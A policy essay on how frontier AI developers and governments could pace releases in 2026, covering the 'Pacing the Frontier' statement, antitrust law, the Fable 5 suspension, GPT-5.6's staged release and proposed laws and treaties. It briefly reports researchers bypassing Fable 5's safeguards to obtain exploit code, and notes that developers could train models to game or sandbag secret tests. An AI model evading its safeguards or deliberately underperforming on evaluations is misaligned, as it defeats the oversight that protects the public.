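Access to private evidence can change how an outsider judges a developer's safety measures. In its October 2026 review of Anthropic's report on misbehaviour by its models, METR said that examples missing from the public version led it to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A competitor who read only the public version would have been too confident in that monitoring.

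Comparing the assessors to bank examiners makes these arrangements sound stronger than they are. Bank examiners work for a government that can fine or close a bank, whereas the assessors can only report what they find. The companies also invited the assessors in, and each company decides what to redact. INPO's inspectors came from the nuclear industry itself, but an insurer and a regulator could act on their findings.

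METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it could perhaps tell each company whether its competitor was keeping to an agreed limit without revealing how close that competitor was to its next model. That would come close to the common auditor that Alaga and Schuett describe. Neither company has announced such a role for METR, and passing information between competitors through a go-between carries legal risks.

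### "Pacing the Frontier"

Employees of rival developers made their most visible joint request on July 28, 2026. In a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier", they warned that automating AI research could push AI's abilities beyond what people can understand or control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development, but they did not call for an immediate slowdown. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organize the statement, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

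The open letter had 1,324 signatures by August 2, according to Willison (2026), *Open letters about AI development*. The signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. A count reprinted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* gives 546 signers from Anthropic (about 10% of its staff), 350 from OpenAI (about 3%) and 199 from Google (about 2%). SpaceXAI, the company behind Elon Musk's chatbot Grok, was notably absent. Nearly a quarter of the first day's signers were anonymous, according to a copy of the list in akrolsmir (2026), *Pacing the Frontier*.

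Axios reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement as companies, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said OpenAI had helped shape its wording. The statement is therefore less like a protest by worried staff than the number of signatures suggests. It is evidence that the companies want the option to slow down, but weaker evidence that they would accept any particular limit.

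The signers wanted different things. John Schulman, chief scientist of the start-up Thinking Machines, hoped the laboratories would design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government stepped in. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he signed because a plan would be better than a panicked response to a crisis. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports a similar view from people familiar with the signers' thinking, who said the companies wanted the option to slow down, with a neutral party able to verify that everyone had done so.

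Four days earlier, a letter organized by Microsoft had instead defended models with downloadable weights and argued that relying on a few closed models is not inherently safe. Eventually 235 companies signed it, including NVIDIA, Amazon and OpenAI. The two positions are compatible in principle, but pacing is much harder to enforce once weights are released, because nobody can recall them.

### From the statement to a proposed agreement

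Politicians quickly supported the statement, but mostly in words. In *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*, Gottheimer (2026), a Democratic congressman from New Jersey, backed it on August 4 and called for mandatory rules.

*A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), by Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, called on all frontier laboratories to establish the Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework immediately. The five signers, two from New York, two from Illinois and one from California, had sponsored their states' AI safety laws. They argued that coordinated pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe, and that AI was likely to advance faster than governments could respond. They did not want the framework to replace legislation. They left the companies to negotiate the trigger, the verifier and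 the penalties, the terms that had determined how well earlier agreements worked.

On September 12 Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which argued that developers must improve AI more slowly so that work on the risks can keep up. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all responded favourably that day. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) observed that acting on this agreement would be harder. President Donald Trump rejected the calls for regulation, and by early December the companies had announced no shared trigger or common verifier. Each company's own measures, such as Anthropic's 14-day limit on using new models for research, bind only that company.

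In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the political scientist Dave Karpf (2026) objected to letting the industry set its own pace. He agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives can start a race to the bottom, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares. An agreement to slow down tends to preserve the companies' current ranking, so the leader may favour it for selfish reasons as well as good ones. A company in third place has more to lose by signing, which is another reason such agreements are hard to reach.

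### Why an agreement to wait may be illegal

The Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms, a test called the "rule of reason". They condemn a few kinds, including price fixing and agreed limits on output, without considering the justification. Felstead, an AI policy fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, argues that a coordinated pause resembles a limit on output, because companies would promise each other not to develop or sell products.

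Safety may not be a defence even under the rule of reason. In 1978 an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding before the Supreme Court, arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings and bridges. The court rejected this argument as a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". A judge might treat AI differently, since the possible harm is much larger and falls mostly on people who never bought the product, but no company can count on that. A company that loses an antitrust case brought by its customers must pay three times their damages.

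A clear trigger, a duty to notify rivals, inspections and penalties all make a pause more likely to hold, but Felstead points out that they also help prove an unlawful agreement under competition law. Most of this table is based on Felstead's assessments, and the row on information sharing comes from other lawyers' comments.

| Arrangement | Does it commit rivals to wait? | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
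| Each developer decides alone | No | Low |
| Developers share information about threats | No | Low, if they leave out sensitive business information |
| Each developer signs with a common auditor | Yes, indirectly | Moderate |
| Developers agree directly to pause | Yes | High |
| A statute requires the pause | Yes | Very low |

Joint work on safety testing and technical standards carries much less antitrust risk than an agreement to delay products. In comments published by the Mercatus Center, Alden Abbott, a former general counsel of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), listed such work among the kinds of AI collaboration that often benefit competition. According to the CEI, a free-market think tank, Abbott would deny protection to bare agreements on price or output, and to exchanges of sensitive business information that a project doesn't need. Sharing test results usually meets this standard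 more easily than sharing release dates. Two laboratories could probably compare how well their filters block requests for help with a weapon, but if they also told each other when they planned to launch, a court might suspect them of dividing up the market.

The companies have less official guidance than they used to. In late 2024 the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their general guidelines from 2000 on collaboration between competitors because they considered them out of date. On February 23, 2026, the agencies asked the public for advice on new ones, according to ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026). The agencies were still revising the guidelines in July, when several antitrust experts told the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) that they wanted the return of safe harbours, which are sets of conditions under which the agencies promise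 not to sue.

Companies that want to cooperate can already reduce their antitrust risk in two ways. They can describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask whether it would sue. They can also form a research joint venture, which a 1984 law requires courts to judge under the rule of reason and exempts from triple damages if it registers with the government. The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller thinks companies have more room to cooperate on safety than the public debate suggests (Miller, *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*). He is probably right about testing and research, but neither route was designed for an agreement to keep finished products off the market.

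### The request for a waiver and the subscribers' lawsuit

In the September essay, Amodei asked the government to mediate discussions between laboratories, or at least to allow them with "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI would welcome consistent federal safety requirements but did not think it needed to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation. They may have had different activities in mind. Amodei wanted protection for talks between rivals, while much of what OpenAI could do to reassure the public, such as publishing its test results, needs no agreement with anyone.

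Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. They want to represent all US subscribers to these services. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports their claim that the companies agreed, mainly through their executives' public statements on September 12, to slow development, and that a slowdown would make subscriptions less valuable. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, adds that the plaintiffs trace the alleged coordination back to "Pacing the Frontier". The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own, and that the companies may ask the government for regulation or an exemption.

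The plaintiffs will have to show that the companies made an agreement, which looks difficult on the public evidence. Executives can praise the same essay on the same day without having promised each other anything, and US law generally protects competitors who petition the government together, as the signers of the July statement did. The plaintiffs may also have trouble showing that subscribers lost anything, because Anthropic, for one, has released stronger models since September. The court had apparently not ruled on the claims by early December 2026.

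Even a weak case can discourage cooperation, because lawyers will now expect any joint statement about pacing to appear in a complaint. But the companies could answer the plaintiffs' main point by making commitments separately and publicly, which the plaintiffs accept as lawful in their complaint.

### Exemption or guidance

Congress could exempt certain safety agreements from antitrust law. Several senators have already tried to add an AI exemption to a defence bill, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026). Felstead made a narrower proposal in Lawfare, that Congress protect safety collaboration as it already protects companies that share information about cyberattacks. A longer paper, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025), also looks for ways to permit cooperation without abandoning the basic principles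 of competition law.

The officials who would enforce an antitrust exemption are suspicious of the AI companies asking for one. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that FTC chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of AI companies that seek more regulation and antitrust exemptions at the same time. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that companies had approached both Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. The "moat" is protection from competitors, which the largest developers might gain if they could agree among themselves how fast anyone may advance.

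Critics outside the administration share this worry. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption a ruse and proposes a structure for safety talks that could operate until Washington provides better leadership. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about the issue in November for *AI & Antitrust* (2026), and most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed clearer guidance from the agencies. The Chamber is a business lobby and chose the experts, so their doubts about an exemption for business are somewhat more persuasive than the same doubts from consumer advocates.

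Guidance would probably be enough for information sharing and joint testing, where the legal risk is already low and the main obstacle is lawyers' caution. It would help less with an agreement to pause. The agencies can promise not to sue, but that promise does not bind state attorneys general or customers, and customers brought the September lawsuit. Companies that wanted a binding agreement to wait would therefore need protection from Congress. An exemption would only permit them to agree, though. A law requiring every developer to wait under the same conditions would remove most of the antitrust problem and also cover a rival that refused to sign.

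## Government rules that apply to every developer

A developer that delays a release alone may lose customers to a rival. A law that makes every developer wait removes most of that risk. Experts told Nolan that the laboratories want Washington to hold every company to the same rules at the same time. In 2026 the US government began to control releases, but it used informal requests and an order to one company.

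### How a common rule changes the choice

In the game described earlier, each firm gets 8 if both wait and 4 if both release. If only one releases, it gets 10 and the other gets 1. Suppose a law fines any firm that releases early, and let c be the expected fine, meaning the fine multiplied by the chance of paying it. Releasing alone is then worth 10 − c, and releasing together 4 − c. If c is above 2, a firm prefers to wait when its rival waits. If c is above 3, it prefers to wait whatever its rival does. Both firms then get 8 and neither pays a fine.

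The rule doesn't work if enforcement is weak. If the fine is 10 but the regulator punishes only one breach in ten, the expected penalty c is 1 and both firms release as before. Uneven enforcement can be worse than no rule for the firm that obeys. If the law is enforced against Firm A but not Firm B, or if B is in a country the law doesn't reach, B releases and A gets a payoff of 1, its worst possible result. The public gains little, because B's model is on sale anyway.

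### The June executive order

President Trump was due to sign an order on AI and cybersecurity on May 21, 2026, but postponed it because he disliked "certain aspects". The postponement reportedly followed calls from David Sacks, his former AI czar, and other technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*).

The version he signed on June 2, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave agencies 60 days to develop classified tests of AI models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency would use the tests to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Agencies also had to design a voluntary framework that would let a developer give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before any other trusted partner received it. The developer and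 the government would choose those partners together.

The 30 days therefore come before a restricted release, and the order sets no waiting period between that release and a public one. It also gives officials no power to stop a model that does badly in the tests. Under one clause, nothing in the section authorizes mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models.

### The directive against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

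Ten days later, on June 12, a Commerce Department directive led Anthropic to take a model off the market. Three days earlier, the company had released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to vetted organizations. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive required it to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone.

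The government did not publish the directive, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* pointed out, so most details come from Anthropic. The company said the letter did not explain the security concern. It later learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

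In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic reported that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, could find the same flaws. Every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the exploit code. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a process set out in law and based on technical facts.

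Export law was poorly suited to this. Under US rules, showing controlled technology to a foreign national can count as exporting it. According to an essay published by Harvard Law Review, those rules are hard to apply here, partly because a model's future outputs do not yet exist when a user gets access. The government could in principle have put the model itself on a list of controlled items, but in May 2025 it had rescinded the rule that would have created a category for model weights.

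On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some American organizations. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the suspension. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the outcome a fragile truce. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocked more harmless coding requests. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its models and safeguards, and computing power to test them.

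The suspension probably did little for public safety. If Anthropic's tests were right, anyone who wanted the abilities described in Amazon's report could still get them elsewhere that evening.

### The staged release of GPT-5.6

Before OpenAI launched GPT-5.6, two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology, asked it to limit the model to partners the government had approved. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model in advance. Axios' source said the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" ability.

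The preview of GPT-5.6 began on June 26 with around 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI complied with the restrictions, but wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* that such a process should not become "the long-term default". The administration cleared a broad launch on July 8.

| | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| When the government acted | Three days after general release | Before release |
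| What it used | An export control directive | A request |
| Who could use the model meanwhile | Nobody outside Anthropic | Around 20 companies at first |
| How long the restriction lasted | 19 days | 12 days from preview to clearance |

### Did the government treat similar models differently?

Anthropic complained that GPT-5.5 stayed on sale although it could do everything described in Amazon's report. This is a strong objection to the stated evidence, but it doesn't show that the two models were equally dangerous. Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic itself calls better than any other at finding and exploiting software flaws. Officials could reasonably have feared that a wider bypass would expose those abilities too.

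GPT-5.6 is a fairer comparison to Fable 5, and the government restricted both models. OpenAI still got better treatment, since it could plan for the restriction and never had to withdraw a product from paying customers. One innocent explanation is that OpenAI had been discussing the launch with the administration since before Anthropic's suspension. But Anthropic had also worked with the government on testing Fable 5 before launch.

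The directive may instead have been politically motivated. The Defense Department had been in a legal and political fight with Anthropic since February, and the administration was trying to designate the company a "supply chain risk", according to Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Transformer, in *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, found it hard to tell whether the directive reflected safety concerns or an attempt to crush a company the administration disliked. Nobody outside the government can determine which it was while the directive remains secret.

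Critics on both the left and the right concluded that the system was not really voluntary. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that the June order had created an involuntary licensing system. The Center for American Progress, on the left, agreed and warned that a president could hold back one company's model while allowing a competitor's. A company is unlikely to refuse a request from a government that has just taken its rival's product off the market. Such pressure could still solve the problem of competition if officials applied one known standard to every company, but they have not shown that they do.

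### The review process at the end of 2026

In June, OpenAI, Google and others were submitting models for review, but Meta had not yet signed an agreement, according to *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (Hale, 2026).

An official said in August that the White House's framework for testing AI models was final (CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*), but the White House did not publish it (CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that the large companies had read it by September, while officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. In mid-October it was still unclear which models the framework covered, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026). The administration also refused to give key documents to the nonprofit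 Protect Democracy Project, despite a September agreement between the two that followed a lawsuit (The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

There is good reason to keep the exact hacking tests secret, because a developer that knew them could train its model to do well on them, or deliberately badly. But publishing the deadlines, the procedure and the list of companies taking part would not help anyone cheat. Unless these are public, a developer that waits cannot tell whether its rivals are waiting under the same rule, and that assurance is the main benefit a common rule should provide.

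The government also has little capacity to test models. The Commerce Department's testing centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. It has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). In October the administration planned to have three of the centre's senior officials report to two White House officials (Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026)). This could bring the centre more money and influence, or make its findings easier to suppress. In September President Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, but by early November the administration had not said how it would monitor the companies.

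The Center for American Progress wants Congress to replace this system with a law. Under that law, the president could restrict a model temporarily but would have to disclose the decision, and courts could review it. Clear standards and quick decisions could also help a licensing law survive a legal challenge, since American courts might treat a model's software or outputs as protected speech.

### What state and European laws require before release

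California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act mostly require disclosure. The EU's AI Act goes further.

| Law | What a developer must do before release | Can officials stop the release? | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish a report on the model, including a summary of its risk assessments, by the day of release | No | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same | No | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
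| EU AI Act | Assess and reduce severe risks | Yes, within the EU | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

SB 53 can still delay a model indirectly, because it penalizes large developers that break their own published safety frameworks. If a framework requires certain safeguards before release, releasing a model without them is illegal. But the developer may rewrite the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. If the framework already lets the developer relax its safeguards when rivals are careless, doing so would not be a breach.

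The bill New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor and legislators later agreed to drop the ban and bring the law close to California's. New York kept a shorter deadline for reporting serious incidents, 72 hours instead of California's usual 15 days.

The EU's rules cover any company that offers a model there, wherever it is based. Under these rules, a model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations is presumed to pose "systemic risk". A voluntary code of practice sets out one way to comply. A company that signs its safety chapter agrees to release a model only if it judges the risks acceptable, and to send the European Commission a report explaining why. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI signed this chapter, while Meta refused to sign the code. Because each company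 judges its own models, the code delays a release only if the company itself finds the risks unacceptable. The Commission can, however, order a company to restrict or withdraw a model, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine companies.

A regional rule can delay a product in one place while it remains available elsewhere. In June 2023 Google postponed Bard's European launch because Ireland's privacy regulator wanted more information. Google kept offering Bard in the United States and launched it in Europe in July. A regional delay protects local users from risks such as a loss of privacy, but it doesn't stop a hacker elsewhere from using the product to attack European companies.

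The American fines are too small to outweigh a valuable launch. A $1 million fine equals about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue at its rate in the third quarter of 2026. The European maximum for a large company is about 11 days' revenue, which is serious but might still be less than a long head start is worth. The power to withdraw a model is probably the stronger deterrent.

State laws also face federal opposition. An executive order of December 2025 was meant to discourage state AI rules and called for federal legislation to override them, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025). Anthropic and OpenAI disagree about how strict state laws should be. Anthropic backed a Massachusetts bill requiring independent tests every six months, while OpenAI endorsed a version without that requirement, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*.

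### The argument from China

David Sacks objected to the restrictions on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's models because American law does not slow Chinese developers. He wrote that the United States had chosen to win the AI race by favouring innovation, and that "We deviate from that strategy at our peril" (Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*). Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) also warned that release limits could help Chinese companies sell competing models abroad.

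How much this matters depends on how far behind the Chinese developers are. An estimate made before the 2026 restrictions put the gap at around six months. In June 2026, however, Axios reported two evaluations in which Chinese systems had caught up with the best American models on cybersecurity. Kimi K2.7's success with the flaws in Amazon's report is consistent with a small gap, but those flaws were simple.

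The earlier formula for expected protection shows what a common rule can still achieve. We can use it to compare a rule that makes every American developer wait 30 days with one developer waiting alone while a rival is, on average, only 16 days from catching up, the time OpenAI took to match Mythos Preview.

| Average time until a developer outside the rule releases | Expected protection from a 30-day wait | Chance that it releases first |
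|---|---|---|
| 16 days (one firm waiting alone) | 13.5 days | 85% |
| 2 months | 23.7 days | 39% |
| 6 months | 27.7 days | 15% |

A rule covering every American developer could therefore roughly double the protection from a short wait. It would help a long wait much less, since waiting six months against rivals six months away would give only 3.8 months of protection. If Chinese models have fully caught up on the relevant ability, even a short wait achieves little.

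Sacks's argument is also weaker against a short delay because a hold on releases costs a developer sales but leaves it free to use the model internally and train the next one. The argument is stronger against limits on training or research, where lost time could mean losing the lead. Delaying a release may even slow some Chinese rivals, which American officials accuse of distillation, or training on the outputs of American models. If the accusation is right, part of the Chinese threat depends on American releases, since nobody can train on the outputs of a model that is not yet available.

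Models with downloadable weights are the hardest to regulate because nobody can recall them. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said Chinese models must meet the same standards as American ones, but Axios noted that detailed standards for American models did not yet exist. The government could forbid American cloud companies to host models that fail a test, which would stop most businesses from using them but few criminals. Anthropic and OpenAI would benefit commercially from restrictions on open models, so Sacks and others suspect regulatory capture, in which large companies shape rules to keep competitors out.

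### An international agreement

Only an agreement between governments could bring both American and Chinese developers under one rule. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is one of the most detailed proposals. The institute is a nonprofit that expects AI much smarter than people to cause human extinction if developers build it with anything like current methods. Scher and colleagues want to stop its development, potentially for decades. They estimate that a pause by the United States alone would delay it by only about six months, and that a pause by the United States and China without global enforcement might last a couple of years before the next developer caught up.

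The United States and China would lead the agreement and press other countries to join. It would ban training runs of more than 10<sup>24</sup> computing operations and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10<sup>22</sup>. The upper limit is one-hundredth of SB 53's threshold, and some existing models exceed it, including the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which used about four times the limit.

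Governments would verify compliance mainly by monitoring chips, because frontier training needs thousands of specialized chips that few companies can make. They would trace existing chips through sales records, electricity use, intelligence work and whistleblowers, and would track new ones from the factory. Anyone with computing power equal to more than 16 of NVIDIA's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep the chips in a monitored facility. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to check whether the chips were training new models or only running existing ones. Tamper-resistant devices on the chips might later do some of this checking.

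The limit of 16 chips would make secret training slow. At half their top speed in low-precision arithmetic, 16 H100s would need about two years to reach 10<sup>24</sup> operations. But they could pass the lower threshold in about a week, so small unapproved runs would be easy to hide. Over time, better algorithms would also let permitted runs produce more capable models. Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict some AI research too. Those restrictions would be much harder to verify, since researchers can exchange ideas without using any chips.

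Scher and colleagues accept that governments do not yet have the political will for their proposal. They also acknowledge that inspections could leak secrets, that the United States would give up its lead, and that the system could help authoritarian governments. Delaying the release of a hacking model by a few months would require far less. A narrower agreement could have both countries run the same tests before release, and outsiders could spot breaches fairly easily. But it would not cover secret training or internal use, which worry Scher and colleagues most.

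### Charging the less careful firm

Governments can also make carelessness expensive without deciding when each model may be released. One way is liability, which makes developers pay for harm after it occurs. There is good evidence from other fields that liability affects behaviour. Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia estimated in 2004 that American no-fault laws, which reduced drivers' liability for accidents, increased traffic deaths by about 6%.

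AI developers would be harder to hold responsible than drivers. If several models could have helped with an attack, the victims may not know which one the attacker used, and the developer could argue that the attacker would have used another model instead. California's Supreme Court faced a similar problem in 1980, when women harmed by the drug DES could not tell which company had made the pills their mothers took. The court let them recover damages from manufacturers in proportion to market share. The same rule would compensate victims of AI misuse, but the developer with the largest market share would pay the most, however careful it had been.

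Liability can also drive useful products off the market. After a wave of lawsuits in the 1980s, most American manufacturers of the whooping cough vaccine stopped making it, and Congress created a separate compensation scheme for vaccine injuries in 1986.

If insurers charge riskier firms more, insurance can make firms pay for carelessness when they make their decisions, before any accident. Haitao Yin, Howard Kunreuther and Matthew White studied underground fuel tanks in a 2011 paper. When Michigan ended a state fund that had paid for cleaning up leaks, owners had to buy private insurance, and those with old, leak-prone tanks paid higher premiums. Leaks fell by more than 20% because owners replaced or closed such tanks.

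Insurers knew a lot about how fuel tanks age, but they have little experience with AI catastrophes. The American nuclear industry partly solved a similar problem by sharing the cost of accidents. If an accident exceeds the responsible plant's own insurance, every operator must contribute, up to about $158 million per reactor. This gives each company a reason to care about the others' safety and supports the industry inspections described earlier. A similar pool for frontier developers could make them watch each other more closely. But a careless member would pass much of its risk on to the rest if everyone contributed the same amount, and a developer outside the pool would pay nothing.

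Governments can reward caution by buying safer products. In the mid-1980s, when few manufacturers offered airbags, the US government ordered about 5,000 Ford cars equipped with them. The order guaranteed Ford a market, but airbags became universal only after Congress required them. A government could similarly buy AI only from developers that pass an independent safety test, which would increase the reward for a firm that delays its launch to meet the standard while a rival goes ahead.

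Government purchasing can also discourage developers from insisting on limits, if they expect to lose government business by doing so. The Center for American Progress links the government's action against Anthropic to the company's attempt to negotiate the terms of a contract for classified work, and notes that OpenAI signed its own contract the next day.
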